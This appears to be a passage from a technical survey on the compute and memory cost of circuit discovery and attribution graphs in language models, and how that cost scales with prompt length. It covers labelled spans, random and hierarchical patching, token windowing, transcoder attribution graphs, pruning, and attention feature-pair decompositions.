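To build a circuit from the scores, Haklay and colleagues start with the output at the last position. At each step, they add the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. They stop at a chosen number of edges and delete any node that has no path back to the input tokens. Taking the edges with the highest scores instead often leaves the input and output unconnected.

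### Labelled spans

Researchers usually average scores over many prompts, which is harder when each position is scored separately. Position 2 may hold "war" in one prompt and the first half of "Black Plague" in another, and the longer phrase also shifts everything after it. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole prompt. "War" and "Black Plague" both become the span "subject", whatever their length.

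The software first scores every edge between tokens. It then sums the scores of all edges connecting the same two components in the same two spans, and averages these sums over the prompts. A schema with k spans gives a graph the same size as a k-token prompt would, however many tokens the spans contain. To test a circuit, the software translates each edge back into all the token-level edges it represents.

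Spans reduce the number of edges that a researcher has to rank and interpret, but not the computation, because scoring still takes place on the full prompt. They also bring back the original problem on a smaller scale, because the software adds up signed scores within each span, so positive and negative scores can cancel. This hardly matters for a span of two or three tokens, but a schema for a question about a document might put 1,000 tokens into a single "document" span, and summing within that span would hide as much as summing over a 1,000-token prompt.

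Either a person or a language model can write the schema. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet three groups of five prompts, asked for a schema for each group, and then asked it to merge the three. In a second version, they also marked the tokens to which the studied model's output was most sensitive, so that important tokens would get their own spans. They used the best of three runs for each setting, in which Claude divided 92 to 100 per cent of the prompts validly, meaning that every token belonged to one span and the spans came in the right order. In one of the other runs, Claude divided only 48 per cent validly. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o didn't meet the required standard.

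Because the spans must come in the same order in every prompt, even IOI needs two schemas, one for prompts that name the recipient first and one for prompts that name her second. Haklay and colleagues treated these as separate datasets. A single schema would have to put both names in one span, which would mix the signals the analysis is meant to separate. The order of content varies far more in long natural documents than in IOI prompts.

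### Smaller circuits for the same behaviour

Haklay and colleagues compared circuits with and without positions on three tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, and Winobias, which tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. They used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. They measured faithfulness mainly by the share of prompts on which the circuit predicts the same token as the full model.

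Position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B with far fewer edges than circuits without positions. On Greater-Than, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness. Some of that reduction may come from how edges are counted, and the rest must come from choosing better edges. An edge in a circuit without positions is present at all 12 tokens of a Greater-Than prompt, so if the comparison counts every copy, an edge that matters at one token is counted 12 times.

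Schemas that used the sensitivity marks did about as well as human ones. Without the marks, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in Greater-Than into one span, while the human schema and the marked schema both separated the first two digits from the last two. The smaller circuits from the unmarked schema were less faithful, which shows that a badly placed boundary can hide something the model uses.

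The researchers chose Winobias prompts on which Llama gives the stereotyped, wrong answer. Small circuits often gave the right answer, which counts as unfaithful. The bias returned only as the circuits grew.

All these prompts are short, at roughly 17 tokens for IOI in GPT-2 small, 16 for IOI in Llama-3-8B and 21 for Winobias. These lengths are estimates based on the edge count in the previous section and the graphs' average sizes, which were about 593,000, 25.7 million and 33.8 million edges, respectively. Keeping positions separate should help more on longer prompts, because a circuit without positions adds more unnecessary copies of each edge as the prompt grows, but these experiments don't test that.

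### Patching random subsets

A researcher can also patch many nodes at once instead of merging positions. Kramár and colleagues include each node in a random subset with probability p, patch the whole subset in one forward pass, and record the change in the metric. After m runs, they estimate each node's effect as the average change in the runs that patched it minus the average change in the runs that didn't, so every run contributes to the estimate for every node.

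The method assumes additivity, meaning that the effect of patching a subset of nodes equals the sum of the effects of patching each node separately. If Iⱼ is the effect of patching node j, then the nodes other than n contribute p × Σ Iⱼ on average, whether or not the run patches n. Subtracting the average for runs that don't patch n from the average for runs that do cancels this contribution and leaves Iₙ.

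The other nodes still add noise, because each run patches a different selection of them. A node that is patched with probability p contributes a variance of p(1 − p)Iⱼ² to a run. Let Q be the sum of Iⱼ² over all nodes except n, so that each run has a variance of p(1 − p)Q. About pm runs patch n and (1 − p)m don't, so the variance of the difference between the two averages is

p(1 − p)Q / (pm) + p(1 − p)Q / ((1 − p)m) = (1 − p)Q/m + pQ/m = Q/m

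The standard error is the square root of Q/m. This formula doesn't include p or the number of nodes, so prompt length affects the error only if it changes the sum of squared effects.

Suppose that 100 of Chinchilla's neuron nodes each have an effect of 1 and all the others have none. Q is then about 100, and 10,000 passes reduce the standard error to 0.1. Among the 2.7 billion irrelevant nodes, the largest estimate expected by chance would be about 0.63, well below 1. So 10,000 passes are enough to pick out the important nodes, whereas a sweep takes 2.7 billion.

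Now suppose that every other node has an effect of either 0.001 or −0.001. Each effect is negligible, but together the 2.7 billion nodes add about 2,700 to Q. The table gives the number of passes needed for a standard error of 0.1 in both cases, for a model of Chinchilla's shape.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Sampling, other effects zero | Sampling, other effects ±0.001 | Sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10,000 | 278,000 | 2.7 billion |
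| 2,048 | 10,000 | 547,000 | 5.4 billion |
| 49,152 | 10,000 | 12.9 million | 129 billion |

In the first case, total compute grows only as fast as the compute for a single pass. In the second, the number of passes soon grows in proportion to T, so total compute scales like that of a sweep, although it stays about 10,000 times smaller. If all nodes had effects of similar size, getting the standard error down to a tenth of that size would take 100 times as many passes as patching each node exactly. How well sampling scales to long prompts therefore depends on whether the extra text adds many small effects. Chinchilla's distribution of effects is unknown, so the figure of 0.001 is only illustrative.

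Additivity is also doubtful at this scale. With p = 0.01, each run changes 27 million neurons on the 1,024-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues show that if pairs of nodes interact, the estimate for a node is off by p times the sum of its interactions with all the others. They tested p = 0.01 and 0.03 because larger values consistently did worse. If effects were additive, p wouldn't affect the variance, so the worse results at larger p suggest that interactions matter in practice.

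Lowering p, the probability of patching each node in a run, reduces this bias, but each node must still be patched in enough runs. For example, 10,000 runs patch each node about 100 times when p = 0.01, but would never patch most nodes when p = 0.000001. If a researcher lowers p on longer prompts to keep the number of patched nodes per run constant, the number of runs has to rise in proportion to the prompt length T, even when only a few nodes matter.

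Sampling works particularly well for averages over many prompts. Each run can use a randomly chosen prompt pair, so testing 120 pairs doesn't require 120 times as many runs, though differences between the pairs add to the noise. However, a random subset almost always includes nodes near the start of the prompt, so the software can't reuse stored activations from a long prefix.

### Blocks and blocks within blocks

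The other way to test nodes together is to patch whole blocks of them and then search inside the blocks with large effects. Kramár and colleagues assign nodes to blocks at random.

The best block size depends on how many nodes are important. With N nodes, blocks of size B and K important nodes in separate blocks, the search takes N/B passes to test the blocks and KB passes to test each node in the blocks that contain important ones. The total is smallest when B is the square root of N/K, which gives 2√(NK) passes. For 100 important nodes in Chinchilla at 1,024 tokens, the best block size is about 5,200 nodes, and the search takes about a million passes. Doubling the prompt length would multiply the passes by only 1.4 if the researcher also adjusted the block size. Kramár and colleagues tested blocks of 2 to 250 nodes.

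Hierarchical patching groups nodes into nested blocks. It starts with the largest blocks, splits the one with the biggest effect into three, and repeats this until it reaches single nodes. If only one of N nodes has any effect, splitting into B parts at each level takes about B × log N / log B passes. The whole number B that minimizes this is 3. Finding one node among 2.7 billion then takes 20 levels and about 60 passes, and doubling the prompt length adds at most three more passes.

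Small background effects also make this search less reliable. With effects of ±0.001 in random directions, the total for a block of n nodes is typically 0.001 × √n. For all 2.7 billion nodes, that is about 52, so a node with an effect of 1 can't be detected in the largest blocks. To keep the background at 0.1, the search has to start with blocks of 10,000 nodes. At 1,024 tokens there are 268,000 such blocks, close to the 278,000 passes that sampling needs, and the number of blocks grows in proportion to T. Both methods have the same limit because they have to separate one node's effect from the combined effect of the others.

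Opposite effects inside a block can also largely cancel. For example, two nodes with effects of 1.00 and −0.95 have a total effect of only 0.05. In Kramár and colleagues' hierarchical version, a smaller block never gets a higher priority than the block that contains it, so both nodes are tested late. Assigning nodes to blocks at random makes it unlikely that two particular nodes share a small block, and a researcher can reshuffle the nodes and search again.

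Blocks that follow the structure of the text don't have that protection. A block containing all heads at the last token of an IOI prompt would include both the heads that promote the right name and those that oppose it, so their effects could cancel. A researcher who patches each paragraph of a long document as a unit could miss a paragraph for the same reason.

### A bound on missed nodes

Kramár and colleagues also use random subsets to check AtP*, a gradient method, for false negatives. They set aside the 1,024 nodes that AtP* ranks highest, then patch random subsets of the rest to see how large an effect could remain among them.

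For each remaining node, they test the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ in absolute value. They reject it if the estimated effect lies far enough below θ, given the standard error. The bound is the smallest θ that they can reject for every node at the chosen confidence level, which is roughly

θ = the largest value of |estimated effect| + c × standard error

where c is about 2.33 for 99 per cent confidence.

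On a long prompt, the largest estimate among billions of nodes is mostly due to chance. In the Chinchilla example with effects of ±0.001, suppose that AtP* has found all 100 important nodes. After 10,000 runs, the standard error for the others is 0.52 and the bound is about 4.5, which is too loose to rule out effects of size 1. The bound falls below 1 after about 200,000 runs and reaches 0.45 after a million. Doubling the prompt length doubles Q, so reaching the same bound takes about twice as many runs. If the remaining effects are close to zero, the bound becomes tight much sooner, because removing the top-ranked nodes has already removed most of Q.

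In one experiment on Pythia-12B, the bound fell fairly early in the sampling to the largest effect that AtP* had missed. For a set of prompts with no large missed effect, the bound kept falling as the runs accumulated, using much less compute than patching 1,024 nodes on every prompt pair. The statistical test assumes that the measured changes roughly follow a normal distribution. It also relies on the additivity assumption, so it could still miss a node whose effect appears only when its partners keep their clean values.

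### Splitting the prompt into windows

Windowing shortens the text that each calculation covers. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a method that scores input tokens instead of internal components. HETA multiplies two quantities for each token. The first measures how much attention flows from that token to the position where the model makes its prediction. The second combines a curvature measure based on Hessian-vector products with the change in the model's prediction when the token is masked.

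The curvature term takes the most compute on long texts. By default, HETA approximates it within 512-token windows that each overlap the next by half. A text of 2,048 tokens has seven such windows. If the software runs each window as a separate prompt and computes one product per token, the products cover 7 × 512² token positions in total instead of 2,048², a reduction by a factor of 2.3. The reduction grows with the text's length, T, because the windowed total is proportional to T and the full total to T².

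Memory falls much further. By the earlier estimate for Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weights and gradients for second derivatives take about 34 gigabytes at 2,048 tokens and 2.1 gigabytes at 512. However, half-overlapping windows can increase the work of an ordinary forward pass. Seven 512-token windows contain 3,584 tokens, so the model processes 75 per cent more tokens than in one pass over the whole 2,048-token text.

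Pramanik and colleagues report that the windowed version of HETA, which also simplifies the Hessian, closely matches the full method with much less computation. They still list reduced efficiency on long texts as a limitation of HETA. Their standard experiments use sequences of 512 tokens, which fit into a single window, so only the runs at 2,048 tokens test windowing. One of their accuracy measures is also hard to interpret. They define it as the share of credit given to relevant text minus the share given to irrelevant text, which can't exceed 1, but they report values of 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA.

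Two tokens always share a window if they are at most 256 positions apart, and never do if they are 512 or more apart. About a third of all token pairs share a window in a text of 2,048 tokens, but fewer than 1 per cent do in a text of 100,000. If a question at the end of a document depends on a sentence 1,500 tokens earlier, no window contains both, so the curvature term can't register their interaction. HETA's other two terms might still give the sentence credit if the software computes them on the full text.

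Windows would also reduce the compute needed for a patching sweep. For a model of Chinchilla's shape at 49,152 tokens, patching every neuron inside half-overlapping windows of 512 tokens would take about 90 times fewer operations than a full sweep, and the number of operations would grow only in proportion to T. But the model would process only short extracts, and it might not behave as it does on the whole document. If it can't answer the question from an extract, the behaviour that the sweep is meant to explain won't occur.

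### From short prompts to long ones

The largest saving would come from finding a circuit on short prompts and assuming that the model uses the same one on long prompts. This assumption may not hold, because Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that small changes to an IOI prompt can change the circuit even when the task and the answer stay the same.

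ACC++ traces a circuit for a single prompt from one forward pass, without a corrupted prompt. It starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. To explain where each attention head among them attends, it splits the residual stream into the contributions of earlier components, then splits each contribution along the directions to which the head's queries and keys respond. It ranks these pieces by their influence on the attention weight and removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats the search from the earlier components that contributed the removed pieces.

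On IOI, the resulting circuits averaged 154 edges in GPT-2 small and 215 in Gemma-2 2B. They fell into clear groups according to the form of the prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuit depended strongly on the order of the two names, while in Pythia-160M it depended on smaller differences in wording. Heads in different groups received different signals, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. When they translated the task into other languages, the model reused many of the same components but often passed different signals between them.

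A list of important heads may therefore carry over to new prompts better than a list of connections. Averaging over prompts can also produce a circuit that combines several mechanisms and describes none of them exactly. Haklay and colleagues avoided one such mixture by splitting the IOI prompts by name order.

Franco and colleagues didn't vary prompt length, so their results don't show that circuits change with it. But if swapping two names is enough to change the circuit, adding several pages of text could well change it too. Their method, ACC++, may also work less well on long prompts, because it explains attention weights that start above a threshold, and a head that spreads its attention over thousands of tokens may not have any.

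Checking whether a short-prompt circuit still works on a longer prompt takes little compute. A researcher could insert unrelated text between the two clauses of an IOI prompt, give that text its own span, and use the schema to carry the circuit over to the longer prompt. Measuring the circuit's faithfulness would then take one run per prompt. A poor result would show that the circuit is incomplete on the longer prompt, but finding the missing parts would require a new search at that length. Even if the result is good, the added text might have brought in mechanisms that this test doesn't detect, such as heads that take over only when others fail.

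## Attribution graphs: one backward pass for every active feature

An attribution graph breaks the computation behind one output into interpretable features and shows how strongly each feature influences the others. Building the full graph takes one backward pass for every feature active in the prompt. About a hundred are active at each position, so a 1,000-token prompt needs about 100,000 backward passes, and total compute grows at least as fast as the square of the prompt length. Pruning makes the finished graph easier to read, and an adaptive version builds only the most influential part of the graph. The standard graph treats attention as fixed, so it doesn't show why the model moved information from one position to another. A later extension does, but it works with pairs of features at pairs of positions, and a 1,000-token prompt has billions of these for each attention head.

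### Replacing the MLPs with features

Heads and neurons are hard to interpret because each often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to express the model's activations as features that are each active on few tokens and often correspond to a recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features that reconstruct an activation. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and reproduces the MLP's output, so it can replace the MLP.

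*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature has an encoder vector, and its activation is the dot product of that vector with the residual stream at one layer, or zero if the result is below a threshold. The feature also has a separate decoder vector for that layer and each later one. Its contribution to the reconstructed MLP output at each of these layers is its activation times the decoder vector for that layer.

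The largest transcoder trained for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of 11.5 per cent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 per cent. Training takes a lot of computation, an estimated 6.9 × 10²¹ operations for Gemma-2-9B, but it happens once and the amount doesn't depend on the prompts that researchers analyse later.

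When transcoders replaced its MLPs, the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected copy for each prompt, called a local replacement model. It adds back the reconstruction errors as constants and freezes the attention weights and layer normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. On that prompt, its activations and output match the original model's exactly.

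### One target at a time

After these changes, the only non-linear step left is each feature's threshold. A feature's value before the threshold is a sum of separate contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and reconstruction errors. Those contributions are the edges of the graph. From a source feature s to a target feature t, the edge is

A(s → t) = aₛ × Σ uₛ,ₗ · (Jₗ eₜ)

where aₛ is the source's activation, uₛ,ₗ is its decoder vector for layer l, and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs over the layers from the source up to the one just before the target. The matrix Jₗ describes how the frozen attention and residual connections link the source's position at layer l to the target. In words, the edge is the source's activation multiplied by how far its output, once carried to the target, points in the direction that the target detects.

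Suppose a source has an activation of 3, one head carries its output to the target with an attention weight of 0.6, and the transported decoder vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the target's encoder. The edge weight is 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the target's other inputs are −0.2 from another feature, 0.1 from a token embedding and 0.4 from an error node, its value before the threshold is 1.2.

To find all the edges into one target, the software takes three steps:

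1. It places the target's encoder vector in the residual stream at the target's layer and position.
2. It runs a backward pass from there through the frozen model, which gives the vector Jₗeₜ at every earlier layer and at every position up to the target's.
3. It takes the dot product of these vectors with the decoder vectors of each active source, and multiplies by the source's activation.

Edge attribution patching needs only one backward pass because it scores every edge by its effect on the same number, the output metric. In an attribution graph, each edge is scored by its effect on its own target, so each target needs a separate backward pass.

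### Growth with prompt length

Ameisen and colleagues report that the compute needed to build an attribution graph grows linearly with the number of active features, and that the backward passes account for most of it. If k features are active at each position, a prompt of T tokens requires kT passes. Each pass also takes more compute on a longer prompt, so the total grows at least as fast as T².

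The frozen model makes each pass cheaper than usual. The gradient skips the MLPs, the queries and the keys, and multiplies only by the value and output matrices, which hold about 2d² of the 12d² parameters in a layer. It also needs only one of the two attention products that take work proportional to T². A pass through all L layers therefore takes about 4Ld²T + 2LdT² operations, and the whole graph takes

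kT × (4Ld²T + 2LdT²) = 4kLd²T² + 2kLdT³

Targets in lower layers or at earlier positions need less computation, which reduces the total but not the exponent. The dot products in the third step add less than 1 per cent when 100 features are active per position and the model's width, d, is 4,096. The two terms are equal at T = 2d, compared with 6d for a patching sweep, so an attribution graph approaches cubic growth at shorter prompt lengths than a sweep does.

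For a model of Chinchilla's shape with 100 active features per position, a graph for 1,024 tokens would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Doubling the length would multiply that by 4.2. Patching every neuron would take about 160,000 times as much compute as the graph, mainly because it needs 2.6 million passes per position instead of 100. The graph takes about 4,000 times as much compute as attribution patching, and on short prompts this ratio grows in proportion to T. An estimate of 100 active features may be too low for a model of this size, given the 235 for Haiku.

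Storage grows even more predictably. The table again assumes 100 active features per position and leaves out the embedding and error nodes, which are fewer. The last column gives the size of a full matrix that stores 4 bytes for each possible source-target pair.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Active features, and backward passes | Possible pairs | Dense matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 2 million | 16 megabytes |
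| 100 | 10,000 | 50 million | 400 megabytes |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 5 billion | 40 gigabytes |

About half of these pairs can't have an edge, because influence runs only to later layers and never to earlier positions. At Haiku's average of 235 features per token, the matrix for 1,000 tokens would take 221 gigabytes. A researcher can therefore run out of memory or reach the software's limits well before running out of compute.

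### Pruning the finished graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. They take the absolute value of each edge's weight and divide it by the sum of the absolute weights of all edges entering the same node, so that each node's input weights sum to one. A path's strength is the product of its edge weights, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output.

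For example, suppose the output receives 3 from feature A and −1 from feature B. Using absolute values, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If A gets half of its input from feature C, then C has an influence of 0.375 through A. Because B's negative sign is dropped, a feature that works against the output can still rank highly.

The algorithm keeps the highest-ranked nodes until they account for 80 per cent of the summed influence. It then recalculates the scores and keeps the edges that make up 98 per cent of the remaining influence. These thresholds are adjustable, and *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses 95 per cent for edges. With the defaults, Ameisen and colleagues typically get about 10 times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer edges, while the share of behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20 per cent.

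They illustrate the trade-off with a prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than errors, counting pruned nodes as errors.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Increasing the graph from 55 to 236 nodes raises completeness by 0.17, so the discarded part is spread over many nodes with little influence each. Pruning can therefore remove features that matter only in aggregate. For example, a long document's formal tone might affect the answer through 20,000 features that each have 0.001 per cent of the influence. Together they would have 20 per cent, but pruning could remove all of them.

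Pruning also starts from the full graph, so it saves no backward passes. At 1,000 tokens, cutting the number of nodes tenfold would still leave 10,000, and cutting the number of edges 500-fold could leave about 5 million. The real factors may differ because they depend on prompt length, but Ameisen and colleagues find even pruned graphs with hundreds of nodes too dense to take in at once.

The influence calculation can also take a lot of compute. The published pseudocode inverts a matrix with a row for each node, which takes work proportional to T³, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations for 100,000 nodes. Ranking nodes by their influence on the output doesn't require the inverse. Edges only run to later layers, so no path has many more edges than the model has layers. The software could therefore start at the output and multiply by the edge matrix once per layer, using about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations each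 time.

### Building only the influential part

For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can build the graph adaptively. The software first finds the edges into the output, then estimates which features influence the output most. It runs backward passes for those features, updates the estimates with the new edges, and repeats this until it has processed a set number of nodes. It counts a feature as an error until it has run that feature's backward pass, because the feature's inputs are unknown before then.

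With a limit of 5,000 nodes, a 1,000-token prompt takes 5,000 backward passes instead of 100,000. Storing only the edges into those nodes takes about 2 gigabytes instead of 40. If the limit stays fixed, total compute grows only as fast as the compute for one pass, and memory grows in proportion to prompt length. But the share of features explored falls from 5 per cent at 1,000 tokens to 2.5 per cent at 2,000.

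This search can miss an important feature that acts through many weak ones. Suppose the output gets 90 per cent of its input from feature A and 1 per cent from each of ten others. All ten get their whole input from feature C, so C has an influence of 10 per cent. A has 20 inputs with an influence of 4.5 per cent each, and each of those has three inputs with 1.5 per cent. The software expands A and these 80 inputs before any of the ten weak features. With a limit of 80 nodes, it never finds C, although only A has more influence. The researcher would see that 10 per cent of the output's input comes from unexplored nodes, but not that all of it comes from C.

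An earlier method, Hierarchical Attribution, stops following weak features during a single backward pass. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), who described it in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, also used transcoders and fixed attention, in GPT-2 small. The method starts at the output, multiplies each feature's activation by its gradient, and stops the gradient at any feature where the product is below a threshold. On 20 IOI prompts, the remaining features recovered more of the answer's logit than features selected after an ordinary backward pass.

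This method uses one forward and one backward pass, so it scales with prompt length as attribution patching does. It gives each feature's total effect on the output, so finding the edges between the selected features still takes one pass per target. It also sums signed effects, so it may drop a feature whose positive and negative paths nearly cancel, whereas a full graph would show both paths.

### One node per turn of a conversation

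A researcher can also reduce the number of passes by defining features over longer stretches of text. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged the residual stream over each turn of a conversation and trained SAEs on the averages. In their example, a conversation with 10 turns and 250 tokens, analysed at four layers with 128 active features each, has about 128,000 nodes at the token level and about 5,000 at the turn level.

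The labelled spans in the previous section merge scores only after the software has calculated them for every token. Here, the target of a backward pass is a feature's average value over a whole turn, so the number of passes depends on the number of turns, not their length. Each pass still covers the full conversation, so doubling the length of every turn roughly doubles the compute when the prompt is short compared with the model's width.

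Der and colleagues used this method to analyse how Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct processes a 14-turn conversation from an existing chat dataset. In the conversation, the assistant refuses a request, then complies, then repeats itself. Pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. They then selected a small subgraph by hand. It linked the repetitive output to a feature for jailbreak attempts, and linked that feature to earlier ones for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers. With features trained on single tokens, they found no jailbreak feature, and the path led to unrelated features such as names of chemical compounds.

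Averaging discards the differences between tokens. When applied to single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE had a normalised reconstruction error of 1.80, worse than the error of 1 from predicting zero everywhere. Turn-level graphs therefore suit questions about topic, tone or persona, but can't show which word in a turn was the source of a name or number.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Attribution graphs take the attention weights as given, and Ameisen and colleagues found that this made the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. In one example, the prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the output, but it leaves out the interesting part of the mechanism, which is that the model attended to that token because it came after an earlier "Aunt".

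Their second example is a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options. It does not show how the model knew that 1945 was right, because that knowledge affects the answer by determining where the heads attend.

In the earlier numerical example, the edge of 0.9 depends on an attention weight of 0.6. If suppressing another feature would reduce that weight to 0.1, the edge would fall to 0.15, but the graph contains no connection from that feature to the weight. RelP also misses this effect, but path patching captures it. The omission may matter more on long prompts, where answering a question often depends on finding the right passage among many.

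### Error nodes and inactive features

The graph represents reconstruction errors as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to an error node ends there. Haiku refused one prompt that used scrambled spelling to ask for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the source of the refusal. They consider the prompt unusual compared with the transcoder's training text. The same problem could affect long documents if the transcoder was trained mainly on short ones.

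A graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features don't appear in the graph. A researcher can add them by hand, but first has to suspect that they matter. Comparing two prompts helps, as it does in activation patching, because a feature that is inactive on one prompt may be active on the other.

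### Predicted and measured perturbations

The replacement model matches the original exactly on the unmodified prompt, but the two can respond differently when a researcher changes a feature. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences then grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the changes.

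Individual influence scores did better. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between a feature's influence on another feature and the measured effect of removing it was 0.72. This supports using graphs to choose which mechanisms to test, but it doesn't show that edge weights reliably predict effects many layers later.

Both tests are easier to pass than they may seem because the researchers froze the attention weights in the original model too, so the results exclude any error from changes in attention. They also note that with attention frozen, an experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because the edge is a fixed linear effect. A more meaningful test is whether a change has the predicted indirect effects through other features.

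Ameisen and colleagues limited their main graph evaluation to 260 short pieces of text because generating graphs takes a lot of computation. Der and colleagues varied the length, testing the 40 strongest edges between layers in each of 300 conversations with two, four or six turns. For each edge, they changed the source feature and measured the effect on the target. The predicted direction was almost always right, but the correlation between predicted and measured effects fell as conversations got longer. This happened with all three kinds of SAE they tried, and turn-averaged features had weaker correlations than features for single tokens. They attribute the decline to indirect effects that accumulate over longer text and that a linear estimate leaves out. Since they tested only the strongest edges, their results don't show how many important edges the graphs missed.

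### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. Before the softmax, a head's score is the dot product of a query and a key, and both are linear functions of the residual stream. If SAE features describe the stream at both positions, the score splits into a sum over pairs of features:

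score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢ · M vⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query position, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the key position, vᵢ and vⱼ are their decoder vectors, and M combines the head's query and key matrices. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the matrix term is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Ge and colleagues had already used this decomposition in GPT-2 small to trace an induction head's attention to features for a repeated token.

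In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. They then removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where certain heads used them to compute keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They made this change in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of heads, probably because other heads take over when only a few stop attending.

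For the multiple-choice question, they found "correct answer" features on option B's tokens, which drew the heads' attention there. Moving these features to another option changed the model's answer. How the model computed these features remained partly unknown, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

Explaining a head's attention is useful only if the researcher knows which edges the head carries. Two transcoder features can be many layers apart, and at each layer in between, information can pass through a head or skip attention. With 12 heads per layer, that makes 13 options per layer, so ten layers give 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion, possible sequences. The number of routes also grows with prompt length, because a route through several heads can pass through different intermediate token positions.

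Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then passes through at most one attention layer, so the software can calculate each head's contribution separately. But edges now cross the original MLPs, which are not linear, so they depend on gradients that may be accurate only for small changes. Transcoders were meant to avoid this kind of approximation.

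### Counting the feature pairs

Even before this extension, Ameisen and colleagues had warned of a "quadratic explosion in complexity" from treating features in pairs. Prompt length adds a second quadratic factor. With k active features in the SAE at each position, one pair of positions gives k² feature pairs. A causal prompt has T(T + 1)/2 pairs of positions, so each head has

k² × T(T + 1)/2

feature pairs. The table assumes 100 active features per position at each layer, and 1,024 heads, as in Llama-3.1-8B.

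| | 20 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of positions | 210 | 500,500 |
| Feature pairs for one head | 2.1 million | 5.0 billion |
| Feature pairs for all heads | 2.2 billion | 5.1 trillion |

Sparsity already greatly reduces the number of feature pairs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes the same kind of sum over all the features an SAE has learned, whether active or not. The SAEs that Ge and colleagues trained have 24,576 features, so there are 604 million possible pairs for one head at a single pair of positions. If 100 features are active on each side, there are only 10,000 pairs.

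The 5.1 trillion values are easier to calculate than to store. With queries and keys of 128 numbers each, calculating them would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations, roughly as many as 80 forward passes of an 8-billion-parameter model. Storing them at 4 bytes each would take 20 terabytes, and no researcher could read more than a tiny fraction of them.

In practice, a researcher starts with one important edge, finds the heads that carry it, and looks only at the positions it connects. The researcher then has 10,000 feature pairs to rank for each head, regardless of prompt length. This makes the method usable on a long prompt if the researcher already knows which edge to examine.

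However, a score at one position doesn't fully explain an attention weight, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at all positions. If one position has a score of 5 and all others have 0, its weight is 0.91 among 15 positions and 0.13 among 1,000. The same feature pairs could produce the score of 5 in both cases. To explain why the head didn't attend elsewhere, a researcher would also need the pairs at every other position, for a total of 10 million pairs for one head and one query in a 1,000-token prompt. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions of these pairs, including negative ones, but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

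Grouping features into a few broader components would shorten the list. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits a head's query into parts that respond to different kinds of information, such as an item's place in a list and the word itself, and calculates how much each part contributes to the score at every key position. Two components on 1,000 tokens give 2,000 numbers per query instead of 10 million. The number still grows with T, but not with the square of the number of active features. The researcher can measure how much of the score the chosen components leave unexplained at each position.

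## Building graphs with open tools: feature caps, run times and skipped prompts

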